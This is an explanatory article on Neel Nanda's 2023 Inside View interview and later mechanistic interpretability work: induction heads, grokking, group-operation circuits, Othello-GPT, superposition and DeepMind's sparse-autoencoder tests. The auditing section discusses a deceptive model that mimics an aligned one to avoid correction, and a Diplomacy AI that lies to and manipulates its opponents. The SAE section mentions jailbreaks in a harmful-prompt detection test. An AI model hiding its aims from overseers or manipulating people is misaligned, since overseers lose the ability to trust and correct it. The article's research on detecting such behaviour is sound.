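# Neel Nanda's 2023 Inside View interview and his later views on mechanistic interpretability

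## The interview and what Nanda hoped for in 2023

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained neural network's internals, which algorithms it has learned. It is needed because engineers don't write the rules a language model uses to answer a question. They choose a design and a training task, usually predicting the next piece of a text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network does the task well. Anyone with access to the network can read those numbers, but they come without an explanation of what they do.

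Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is one of the best-known people in mechanistic interpretability. In 2023 he discussed the field with Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View. The 124-minute episode, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023), came out on 21 September. They had probably recorded it seven weeks earlier, because in the transcript, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Trazzi turns a remark of Nanda's into a mock headline and dates it 3 August. Nanda swears, exaggerates and teases throughout, and some of his most quotable lines are jokes.

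Nanda had come to mechanistic interpretability fairly recently. He finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and nearly went into finance, but instead spent a year on internships to find out what AI safety research involved. He did theory at the Future of Humanity Institute, fairness and robustness at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He told Trazzi that all three were "a bit of a mess". The AI company Anthropic then offered him a job under Chris Olah, whom Nanda credits with founding the field. There he helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which sets out how to break a language model into parts that researchers can study separately.

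After leaving Anthropic, Nanda worked independently. His study of how a tiny network does modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) persuaded him that he could lead his own research. He was about to join DeepMind when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP in early 2023. By that summer he was mentoring nine junior researchers in his spare time and considering a larger role in leading DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He now says in *About Me* that he runs the team.

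In the 2023 interview, Nanda estimated that 30 to 50 people worked on mechanistic interpretability. He urged listeners to hurry if they wanted to get in early, joking that "we'll definitely have solved this thing next year". When he spoke to the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, he put the number of people in the field at a couple of hundred.

### Neurons, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). It passes these vectors through a series of layers that compute new ones. The network's parameters are the numbers that training fixes, and its activations are the vectors it computes while processing a particular input.

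A neuron is a single entry in the activations of certain layers. To get its value, the network takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a simple function to the result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers had found neurons with plain meanings in image networks, such as one that responds to car wheels, so they had reason to hope they could understand a whole network neuron by neuron. This mostly doesn't work in language models, where one neuron can respond to unrelated things. Nanda gave the example of a neuron that responds to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to Barack Obama and to list variables in Python code. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

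In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines a feature as a property of the input, such as "this text is Python code" or "this token ends the phrase Eiffel Tower". He concedes that the idea is fuzzy. In practice, people use the word for properties that the network represents internally.

As for how it represents them, the hypothesis Nanda found most plausible in 2023 was linear representation, the storing of a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If *x* is the activation vector and *d* is the direction for "this text is in French", the strength of the feature is the dot product

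*x · d* = *x*₁*d*₁ + *x*₂*d*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*d*ₙ

With only two dimensions, an activation of (3, 1) and a French direction of (0.6, 0.8) would have a dot product of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, while an activation of (−0.8, 0.6) would give zero. A neuron with a clear meaning is the special case where the direction lies along a coordinate axis. Nanda expects features to be directions because networks consist largely of linear algebra. A layer can do little with its input besides add vectors, scale them and project them onto directions, so later layers can easily use a feature stored as a direction.

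Modern language models use a design called the transformer, and its central object is the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, a vector that runs through the whole network. A layer takes the current vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *f*ₙ is what the layer computes. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model that researchers like for its size, the vector has 768 entries and each of the 12 blocks contains 3,072 neurons. Nanda draws the stream as a wide channel and the layers as small detours from it, whereas textbook diagrams usually show the layers as a thick central stack and the additions as thin lines around the side. He draws it this way because the vector passing straight through is much larger than what any layer adds, and because most of the mechanisms researchers have found skip several layers. Attention layers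 copy information from one token position to another, and the layers of neurons then process it.

This gives researchers a convenient place to look, and the simplest tool for looking is a linear probe. Suppose someone wants to know whether a network registers which words are nouns. They collect sentences, label each word, run the text through the network, and save the residual stream after, say, layer 17. Then they fit a classifier of the form

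*p*(noun) = σ(*w · x* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the fitting procedure chooses the vector *w* and the constant *b* to match the labels. The vector *w* is itself a direction. If the classifier does well on words it has not met before, the information is present in the activations in linear form.

Nanda told Trazzi that probing was "slightly conceptually cursed" for two reasons. First, a clever enough probe might compute the answer itself. If you used GPT-3 as a probe on a very stupid language model, GPT-3 could spot the nouns whether or not the smaller model had, so a probe has to be too simple to compute much. Second, even a simple probe finds only a correlation. Information can be present in the activations without affecting the output, and to find out whether it does, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens.

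### What Nanda thought researchers could understand

Nanda began his definition of the field for The Inside View with what he called a "bold hypothesis". He thought most of machine learning treated networks as black boxes. He assumed that they contain real structure, because training leads them to algorithms, and that the algorithms that fit most naturally into a network's architecture tend to make sense to people. He added that nothing in training rewards a network for being easy to read, so if people can follow what it does, that is a by-product.

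Nanda's best evidence from language models was the induction head, which helps a model predict repeated text. The word "Nanda" is unlikely to follow "Neel" unless "Neel Nanda" has already appeared in the same text. To use that repetition, the model must find the earlier "Neel", identify the token that followed it, and predict the same token again. But attention compares the current position with each earlier position separately, so the comparison doesn't show which earlier positions were neighbours. The model solves this in two steps. First, one attention head (a component of an attention layer) copies to each position the identity of the token just before it, so the position of "Nanda" also carries the information "preceded by Neel". Then a head in a later layer matches the current "Neel" against that information, attends to "Nanda", and raises its probability. The mechanism works even on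 repeated sequences of random tokens, which rarely appear in training data.

Olah's group at Anthropic, which included Nanda, found this in a two-layer network with no neurons, then in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda later found it in DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. He considered this one of the best vindications so far of studying tiny networks.

Nanda stated his optimism most exactly when he answered a question from Siméon Campos, an earlier guest on the podcast, about how far interpretability could go. He guessed that researchers could in theory take anything done by GPT-4, then the strongest language model on the market, and answer most reasonable questions about it, such as why it did that or whether it was capable of some other behaviour. He thought the field was "much more bottlenecked by sucking at interpretability than the models being inherently uninterpretable".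 He allowed that some other architecture might well be easier to read, but thought people who were smart enough and tried hard enough could cope with this one.

This was a claim about what is possible in principle, and he had been just as explicit that the field was far from it in practice. When Filan asked him on AXRP what the field could handle, he said that researchers were "currently just kind of bad at everything", though better with attention heads than with neurons. He thought full reverse-engineering of a leading model would most likely come once AI systems could do much of the labour, and said it was "not a thing we're near today". The induction head is also far simpler than GPT-4. It carries out a rule that fits in one sentence, and success in reverse-engineering it does not settle whether the rest of a large model can be explained as neatly. While researchers are bad at interpreting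 models, they cannot easily tell whether the fault lies with their tools or with the models themselves. Nanda guessed that it lay with the tools.

### Auditing a model for deception

Near the end of the interview, Nanda pointed out that Trazzi had not asked him why mechanistic interpretability mattered for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He began with another joke, that researchers could look inside the model, see that "the evil neuron is activating", switch it off and declare alignment solved. He immediately added that he did not expect that to work.

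Auditing was probably the use of interpretability that Nanda was "most bullish on". A model might behave well because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has learned to tell people what they want to hear. A sufficiently capable deceptive model has a reason to behave exactly as a well-meaning one would, to avoid correction. Behavioural tests would then give the same result for both, and only their internal algorithms would differ. Nanda concluded that interpreting a system would eventually be the only way to tell whether it was aligned.

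The view was typical of him that year. Filan had asked whether the main point was to examine particular systems or to build a general science of deep learning, and Nanda found the first somewhat more compelling. He also ranked possible successes. It would be reasonably useful if a large team could search one system for signs of misalignment in two years. It would be more useful if someone could form a fair idea within a day of whether a system was deceptive, and better still if other safety researchers could run automated checks on their own methods. His example of the danger was an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. He thought it lied to its human opponents and manipulated them, but its messages looked perfectly reasonable, so someone who studied only the messages might never notice.

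The argument depends on the phrase "exactly as". If deceptive models sometimes slip up, behavioural tests keep some of their value and interpretability becomes one check among several. Even if the argument is right about behaviour, it shows only why an internal audit would be worth having. Nanda was far less confident that anyone could carry one out.

### His doubts

Towards the end of the interview, Nanda said of mechanistic interpretability that "we might just completely fail", and that anyone counting on the field to solve the problem "should please not, man". He said the field had many problems, and that "we suck at it and we don't know if it'll work". A few minutes before warning people not to count on it, he had called it "big if true", an ambitious bet that people can really understand AI systems. That might turn out to be impossible, or researchers might have to settle for weaker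 and messier methods.

Nanda contrasted his approach with that of Collin Burns, who had developed a method for finding a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Nanda thought the method was easy, efficient and better than nothing, but he called it far from foolproof, and it came with no detailed account of why it worked or what exactly it tracked. He insisted that he was not ranking the two approaches. His own aimed at a detailed understanding of the mechanism, though he accepted that it might never achieve this.

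Some people also fear that networks will rely on abstractions no person has thought of yet. Nanda did not expect this to be a great obstacle for systems up to roughly human level, because so much of what models do is "just not conceptually that hard". But he expected that more capable models would eventually work out the equivalent of "22nd century quantum mechanics", and that he would then be "kind of screwed". This is in tension with his hopes for auditing, because the deceptive model he worried about is a very capable one, and more capable models are more likely to have concepts that their auditors lack.

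Nanda gave no odds in 2023. In 2025, after giving up on full understanding, he told 80,000 Hours that he had initially seen a low chance of an incredibly big deal. His memory of his past confidence is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what he told Trazzi.

Nanda's most frequent doubt was about researchers' own judgment. He warned that it is "so, so easy to trick yourself", because a neat story about a network can fit every experiment so far and still be wrong. He admitted that this might have happened with one of his own papers, since other researchers had published a rebuttal that he had not yet read. When Trazzi asked for an algorithm that researchers had actually found inside a network, Nanda chose the one he was most confident was really there, which came from a one-layer network that did modular addition.

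## Grokking and Othello-GPT: what small networks showed

Nanda came to modular addition through a puzzle called grokking. In 2022 a group reported training small networks on tasks like this one while holding back some of the possible sums. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the rest, which usually indicates memorization. After much more training on the same examples, they abruptly learned to do the unseen sums too. Nanda told The Inside View that the discoverers supposedly noticed this because they had left a failed run going over a weekend, a story he hoped was true. Because the networks were tiny and the tasks clean, he thought that if any mystery suited mechanistic interpretability, it was this one.

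### How the network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. In this arithmetic, sums wrap around to zero at 113, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network takes in two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

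Nanda did not expect to find trigonometry. The network treats each number as an angle. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores the input *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. There are only 113 possible inputs, so it can use a lookup table instead of calculating these values. When people marvelled that the network had learned trigonometry, Nanda replied that "it memorized 113 numbers. Not that hard, man."

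The attention and neuron layers then multiply these values together to get the angle of the sum:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

With *k* = 1, the numbers sit in order around the circle. The number 100 is at 318.6°, with cosine 0.75 and sine −0.66, and 30 is at 95.6°, with cosine −0.10 and sine 1.00. The first identity gives 0.75 × (−0.10) − (−0.66) × 1.00 ≈ 0.59, which is the cosine of 54.2°, the angle of 17. The two angles add up to 414.2°, which is the same position on the circle as 54.2° because a full turn is 360°.

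Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For *c* = 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which makes the angle a full turn and gives the cosine its maximum value of 1. For *c* = 18 the cosine is 0.998, so with a single frequency the right answer scores only slightly higher than a wrong one.

The network solves this by adding the scores from several frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With *k* = 14, the answers 9 and 25, which are 8 away from the right one, score 0.998. With *k* = 35, they score −0.990. The two scores add up to 2 for the right answer and 0.008 for these wrong ones. Answers 16 away still score high on both frequencies, but their score for *k* = 52 is negative, which lowers their total. With all five frequencies, 17 scores well above every other answer.

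To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five improved them, cutting the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. The researchers also trained four more networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting values. All four used the same method, but with different frequencies and only three or four of them.

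### Why the improvement looks sudden

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it at earlier points in training. Their most informative measurement was excluded loss, the partly trained network's error on the training examples after they deleted the five key frequencies from its output. The deletion would barely increase the error of a network that had memorized its answers, but a network that relied on rotations would fail.

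| Phase | Passes over the training data | Training loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | falls | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | low | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | levels off | drops suddenly |

The middle row is the most important. The ordinary losses showed no visible change for 8,000 passes, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network was gradually moving from memorized answers to rotations. It still failed on unseen sums because the memorized part was interfering, and it succeeded once training had removed that part. Nanda summed up grokking as "gradual generalization followed by sudden clean up".

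Nanda thought the network switches methods because of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Memorization is easier to reach, but the rotation method does the same job with smaller parameters, so the penalty slowly favours it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. He told The Inside View that this explanation was partly a guess, but it has since gained support. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later group treated grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient generalizing one. On that basis they predicted two new effects, including "ungrokking", in which a network loses its ability to generalize, and confirmed both by experiment.

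However, researchers can calculate excluded loss only once they know the finished algorithm, so they can use it to explain a jump in ability but not to warn of one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The dispute over permutations

Networks also grok tasks with no obvious connection to circles, such as combining permutations (reorderings) of five items. There are 120 of these, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example. Nanda raised the puzzle at a party, where Sam Marks and Joe Benton suggested representation theory, which studies how matrices can stand in for the members of a group. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle. For five items, they can be the rotations and reflections of a four-dimensional tetrahedron,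 which permute its five corners.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks turn the two permutations *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiply them, and score each candidate *c* by

tr(ρ(*a*) ρ(*b*) ρ(*c*)⁻¹)

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. With rotations the formula becomes 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), so the modular addition algorithm is a special case.

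Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn the same things when they train on similar tasks. The permutation task can test this because a group can have several basic representations, each with its own matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in the random seed. Most used the tetrahedron and a one-dimensional representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even, but some used others, and the number of representations varied too. The researchers concluded that universality held only in a weak form, because the networks shared a family of methods but which ones each network used depended on chance. Nanda hoped that researchers might one day draw up a "periodic table" of the algorithms networks can learn. He had no good explanation for why networks learned some representations more often than others.

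The rebuttal he mentioned in the interview was probably *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023). It appeared afterwards, in December, so he had presumably heard of a draft. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank him for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him.

Stander and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence that it multiplied matrices, except in the trivial one-dimensional case. Instead, they found neurons that check where particular items end up. Suppose a neuron checks whether two permutations, applied in turn, move item 1 to place 5. This happens exactly when the first moves item 1 to some place and the second moves whatever is in that place to place 5. The first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, depending on where it puts item 1. The second contributes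 the negative of the number for the place whose item it moves to place 5. The two contributions cancel exactly when the places match. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of item and place, are enough to identify the answer. The permutations that move item 1 to place 5 form a set called a coset, so Stander and colleagues called these mechanisms coset circuits.

Stander and colleagues backed this up by altering the networks. In 126 of 128 networks, deleting the neurons that did not follow cosets left accuracy unchanged. The networks' neurons normally output zero when their input is negative, so they miss half the cases in which the contributions fail to cancel. Making the neurons respond equally to positive and negative inputs lowered the loss, which the matrix account does not predict. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the original evidence fitted both accounts, and they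 could not replicate the rest.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tried to reconcile the two and found that the neurons have both properties. In networks that use the tetrahedron, each neuron corresponds to a pair of the tetrahedron's corners. The representation's matrices permute the corners, so what a permutation contributes to the neuron depends only on where it sends a corner, and all the permutations in a coset send that corner to the same place. This also explains why networks prefer the tetrahedron, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. It needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons, while a representation of the same dimension that networks learn less often needs 100.

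But in Wu and colleagues' view, neither earlier paper had explained how the neurons work together. They tested this by turning explanations into computer programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation lets the program take shortcuts. Across 100 networks, the program based on the coset explanation never guaranteed more than 0% accuracy. The program based on their own explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input, and nothing for most of the others. A failed guarantee does not refute an explanation, because the program may underestimate the network's accuracy. But when they inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not work the way their explanation described.

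Chughtai and colleagues were therefore right that the neurons sort themselves by representation, but they had not shown how the neurons could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues were right about cosets and that the original evidence could not single out one algorithm. Their claim to have completely reverse-engineered the network was also too strong, as Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated Stander's interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe.

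Later work has built on both sides. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) extends the matrix account to new tasks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that each neuron in a simplified network settles on a single representation, whatever the group. They trained the network on every possible pair, so the proof does not cover grokking, which requires examples held out of training.

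The modular addition result has lasted better. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues did not explain how such simple neurons produce products of sines and cosines. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) offers an answer based on approximate cosets. The answer adds to the 2023 account without overturning it, and it links the addition networks to the permutation ones.

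The dispute bears on Nanda's hope of auditing large models. These networks had one hidden layer, the task was completely specified, and the researchers could test every input. Yet two teams proposed different algorithms, and a third could verify its own explanation in only about half the networks. Nanda's warning that researchers easily trick themselves applied even to networks this simple.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

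Othello-GPT is a transformer that other researchers trained to predict the next move in the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs and capturing each other's. Its input was only lists of moves, but the researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. This excited people because it seemed to show that a network trained only to predict what comes next can build a model of the world that produced its data.

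Linear probes had failed to find the board state, and the researchers had needed nonlinear ones. This bothered Nanda because he believed that networks store features as directions, in which case a linear probe should have worked.

Nanda found that linear probes did work once he changed what they looked for. The original probes had looked for black and white discs, but the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the game is symmetrical and the network has to predict moves for both sides, this coding lets it use the same rules on every turn. The first linear probes failed because the direction for "current player's disc" means black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed direction can stand for "black" throughout the game. A nonlinear probe can work out a disc's color by combining whether it is the current player's and which color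 is moving.

The result supports linear representation and shows how a wrong guess about which features a network uses can make a simple representation look complicated. It is weaker evidence about how the network works out the board. Nanda pointed out that a transformer cannot keep updating a board after each move, as a person would, and has to compute the whole position in parallel. It might do this with one general procedure, or with many local rules that each determine a few squares in particular situations. Probes that read the squares one at a time could succeed in either case. The difference matters in unusual positions, where the local rules could together give a board that no sequence of legal moves would produce.

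### Whether the lessons carried over to large models

Induction heads are still the best argument for studying small networks, because researchers first found them in a two-layer model and, according to Nanda, they also appeared in basically every larger model anyone had checked. The evidence for the largest, Chinchilla, comes from Nanda's own examination of the model, which outsiders could not repeat because DeepMind had not released it.

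The modular addition work is weaker evidence. Nanda valued it as a proof of concept that ambitious reverse-engineering was "even remotely possible", and it showed that a network can contain an exact algorithm that nobody programmed into it. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and he and his colleagues noted that their measurements were specific to small networks on one task. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measurements most completely.

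Nanda never treated results from toy models as enough on their own. He complained in 2023 that people drawn to AI safety by theoretical arguments liked to play with toy models and form elegant hypotheses about real ones, and that these hypotheses turned out to be wrong. Some wrote detailed research proposals without a step for checking the theory in a real language model, which he called "a really crucial mistake". Induction heads count as a success by his standard because researchers did check the theory in real language models.

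His team has since moved further away from toy models. In December 2025 it listed the research settings it considered robustly useful, and toy models were not among them. This was a judgment about where to spend effort, and it does not make the earlier findings false.

The addition network was also unusually tidy. In 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in activity, so Nanda and colleagues could group most of the neurons by frequency and study each group separately. Researchers cannot sort a language model's neurons this way until they have dealt with superposition.

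## Superposition and the test of sparse autoencoders

Nanda told The Inside View that superposition was probably the biggest open problem in mechanistic interpretability. It was the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. If that explanation was right, researchers would need a way to separate the overlapping features before they could interpret a language model.

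Polysemanticity is something researchers observe in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes Nanda's glossary on the difference. A network with two neurons and two features might store each feature along a different diagonal. Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not overlap, and rotating the axes by 45° would give each feature its own axis. When there are more features than dimensions, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

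### Why rare features can share space

A space with *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the maximum number grows exponentially with *n*. In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, which has 768 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04, so a later layer that reads a feature along one direction picks up only a little of a feature along the other. Researchers call this unwanted signal interference.

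Interference does the most harm when overlapping features are active together, but most features are rarely active. If two independent features are each active with probability *p* = 0.01, both are active with probability *p*² = 0.0001, and exactly one is active with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.0198. If they share a dimension, the network therefore processes one alone 198 times as often as both together. If each were active half the time, both would be active on a quarter of all inputs, and the interference would outweigh the benefit of sharing a dimension.

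Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network would learn to make this trade. They invented a list of features *x*, most of them zero on any given input, and trained a small network to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The training loss was the sum of the squared errors (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², each weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When all were always present, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

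The pentagon works when only one feature is active at a time. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a single active feature gives a reading of 1 in its own direction, 0.31 in the two next to it and −0.81 in the other two. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, only the active feature is left. But if two features that are not neighbours are active together, each reads only 0.19 and is set to zero, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and stays positive.

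This showed that training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues had built the features themselves. They wrote that their best evidence for the model's relevance was how well its predictions fitted researchers' observations of polysemantic neurons in real networks. The argument therefore depended on researchers having interpreted those neurons correctly.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters by training probes that could use only a few neurons at a time. Some of the clearest cases were compound phrases. A model receives "social" and "security" as separate tokens and has to work out that together they mean something else. In the early layers, the neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of a handful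 of them identified it reliably. Nanda considered such phrases especially well suited to superposition because the same two words cannot be both "social security" and "blood pressure", so the features for the two phrases never need to be active at once.

He also distinguished two kinds of superposition. A network can store more features than its residual stream has dimensions, or it can compute more features than it has neurons. The compound phrases are evidence for the second kind, which researchers were still debating in late 2026.

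### A dictionary for activations

Elhage and colleagues knew what their features were. Nobody has such a list for a language model, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover one from the activations alone. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Df* + *c*

The columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions. Each entry of *f*, called a latent, gives the strength of one direction, and there are usually many times more latents than dimensions in *x*. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimize

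‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*fᵢ*|

The first term penalizes inaccurate rewriting, the second penalizes using many latents at once, and λ sets the balance between them. If features are rare directions added together, the total penalty should be lowest when the autoencoder rewrites an activation using only the few features present. Researchers hoped each latent would then match one understandable feature.

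In October 2023 Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to a one-layer language model. On a 14-point scale of how well a rater could explain them, the median neuron scored 0 and the median latent sample scored 12. The method needed no labels, and researchers could hope to scale it up with more computing power. Trazzi had released Nanda's interview about two weeks earlier, and it does not discuss SAEs.

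Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind soon took up sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a 2024 progress update, the team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and do more basic science on them. It also tried SAEs on the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, but found that network too simple to stand in for a language model. Later that year, the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for DeepMind's open Gemma 2 models.

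But without a list of the true features, researchers had no way to check a dictionary. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a model's activations at a single layer with the SAE's version usually made its predictions about as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though the conversion into computing power was difficult. He thought the field did not know how to evaluate SAEs, but guessed that they could be useful anyway.

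### DeepMind's test

In March 2025 the team published a test of that guess, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), with Nanda as last author. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that other methods could not easily do. The researchers chose a task that people outside interpretability cared about, that could produce a clear score, and on which they expected SAEs to have an advantage.

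The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters. A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The researchers had 4,046 training examples. Their main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from different datasets and included harmless requests that sounded harmful. They also added jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful prompts and kept certain jailbreaks out of the training set.

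The team compared two kinds of classifier that read the model's activations at layer 20. An ordinary linear probe could use the whole activation vector, while a sparse probe could use only one SAE latent or a set of 2 to 50. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data, where it could exploit every small regularity. They expected the sparse probe to do better on new data, because a few meaningful concepts should carry over while accidental regularities would not.

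The linear probe instead did better on new data, scoring about 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. Sparse probes with five or more latents were close to perfect on familiar data but transferred worse. The team suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs were at a disadvantage because their training data had not included the model's own chat responses. Fine-tuning them on such responses closed about half the gap.

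Part of the problem was that the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations left out information that mattered much more on new prompts than on familiar ones. When the researchers trained a linear probe on these reconstructions, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 out of distribution, or by 0.039 with a fine-tuned SAE.

SAEs did help in one way that the scores do not measure. While looking at which latents best separated the two classes, Smith and colleagues found one that seemed to respond to question marks. The harmful prompts in their training data were all instructions, while the harmless set included questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, which presumably improved the linear probes too. They doubted that they would have noticed the question marks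 from linear probes alone, but added that Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws in other datasets more simply, by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe scored highest.

### The decision and the objections

The team decided to do less research on understanding and improving SAEs, at least in the short term, but still recommended them for exploring failures that nobody could explain. Smith and colleagues called their own result disheartening but not enough to change course by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues had compared the two kinds of probe across many datasets and found that SAEs won rarely, and mostly when many of the labels were wrong. Other groups had reported poor results using SAEs to remove knowledge from models. According to *Methodological disaster zone*, SAEs also lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for steering models. An Anthropic group had found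 a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting misuse of biology, but most of the successes that Smith and colleagues knew of were in niche or contrived settings. Smith and colleagues argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, good uses should not be so hard to find.

As an example of research it would now do less of, the DeepMind team described its work to reduce the number of latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. These latents often have no clear meaning. The usual penalty in DeepMind's SAEs counts active latents, so it is the same for one latent that fires on 10% of tokens as for ten that each fire on 1%. The team kept this penalty and added a term that grows with the square of each latent's frequency. The added term is ten times as large for the single latent as for the other ten combined. This change removed most of the high-frequency latents and made the SAE's reconstruction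 of the model's activations only slightly less accurate. But an SAE can improve on such measures without becoming more useful for anything else.

Sam Marks, one of the two people who had suggested representation theory to Nanda, disagreed with how the team interpreted its result. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable latents, a sparse probe might still generalize no better than a linear one. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. He also thought that if linear probes did better, people should be less confident in interpretability as a whole, because someone who uses a probe only to classify does not need to understand the model's internals.

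Marks thought a fairer test would let a person read the latents and discard the irrelevant ones. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents for gender without using any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting gendered words had since been shown to work well on the same task, so the task was easier than he had thought.

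The team shared some of these doubts. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become much less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. If harmful intent is not a single concept in the model, the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. Nanda replied to Marks that he would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He said he had also changed his mind because of known defects such as absorption, in which a latent for a general property stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S might miss "short" because "short" has its own latent.

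The experiment clearly favors the linear probe for detecting harmful prompts, which performs better and takes less compute. The result is much weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one team member, writing in a personal capacity, had already questioned whether a true set of such concepts exists, and by March 2025 the team as a whole was unsure that it did.

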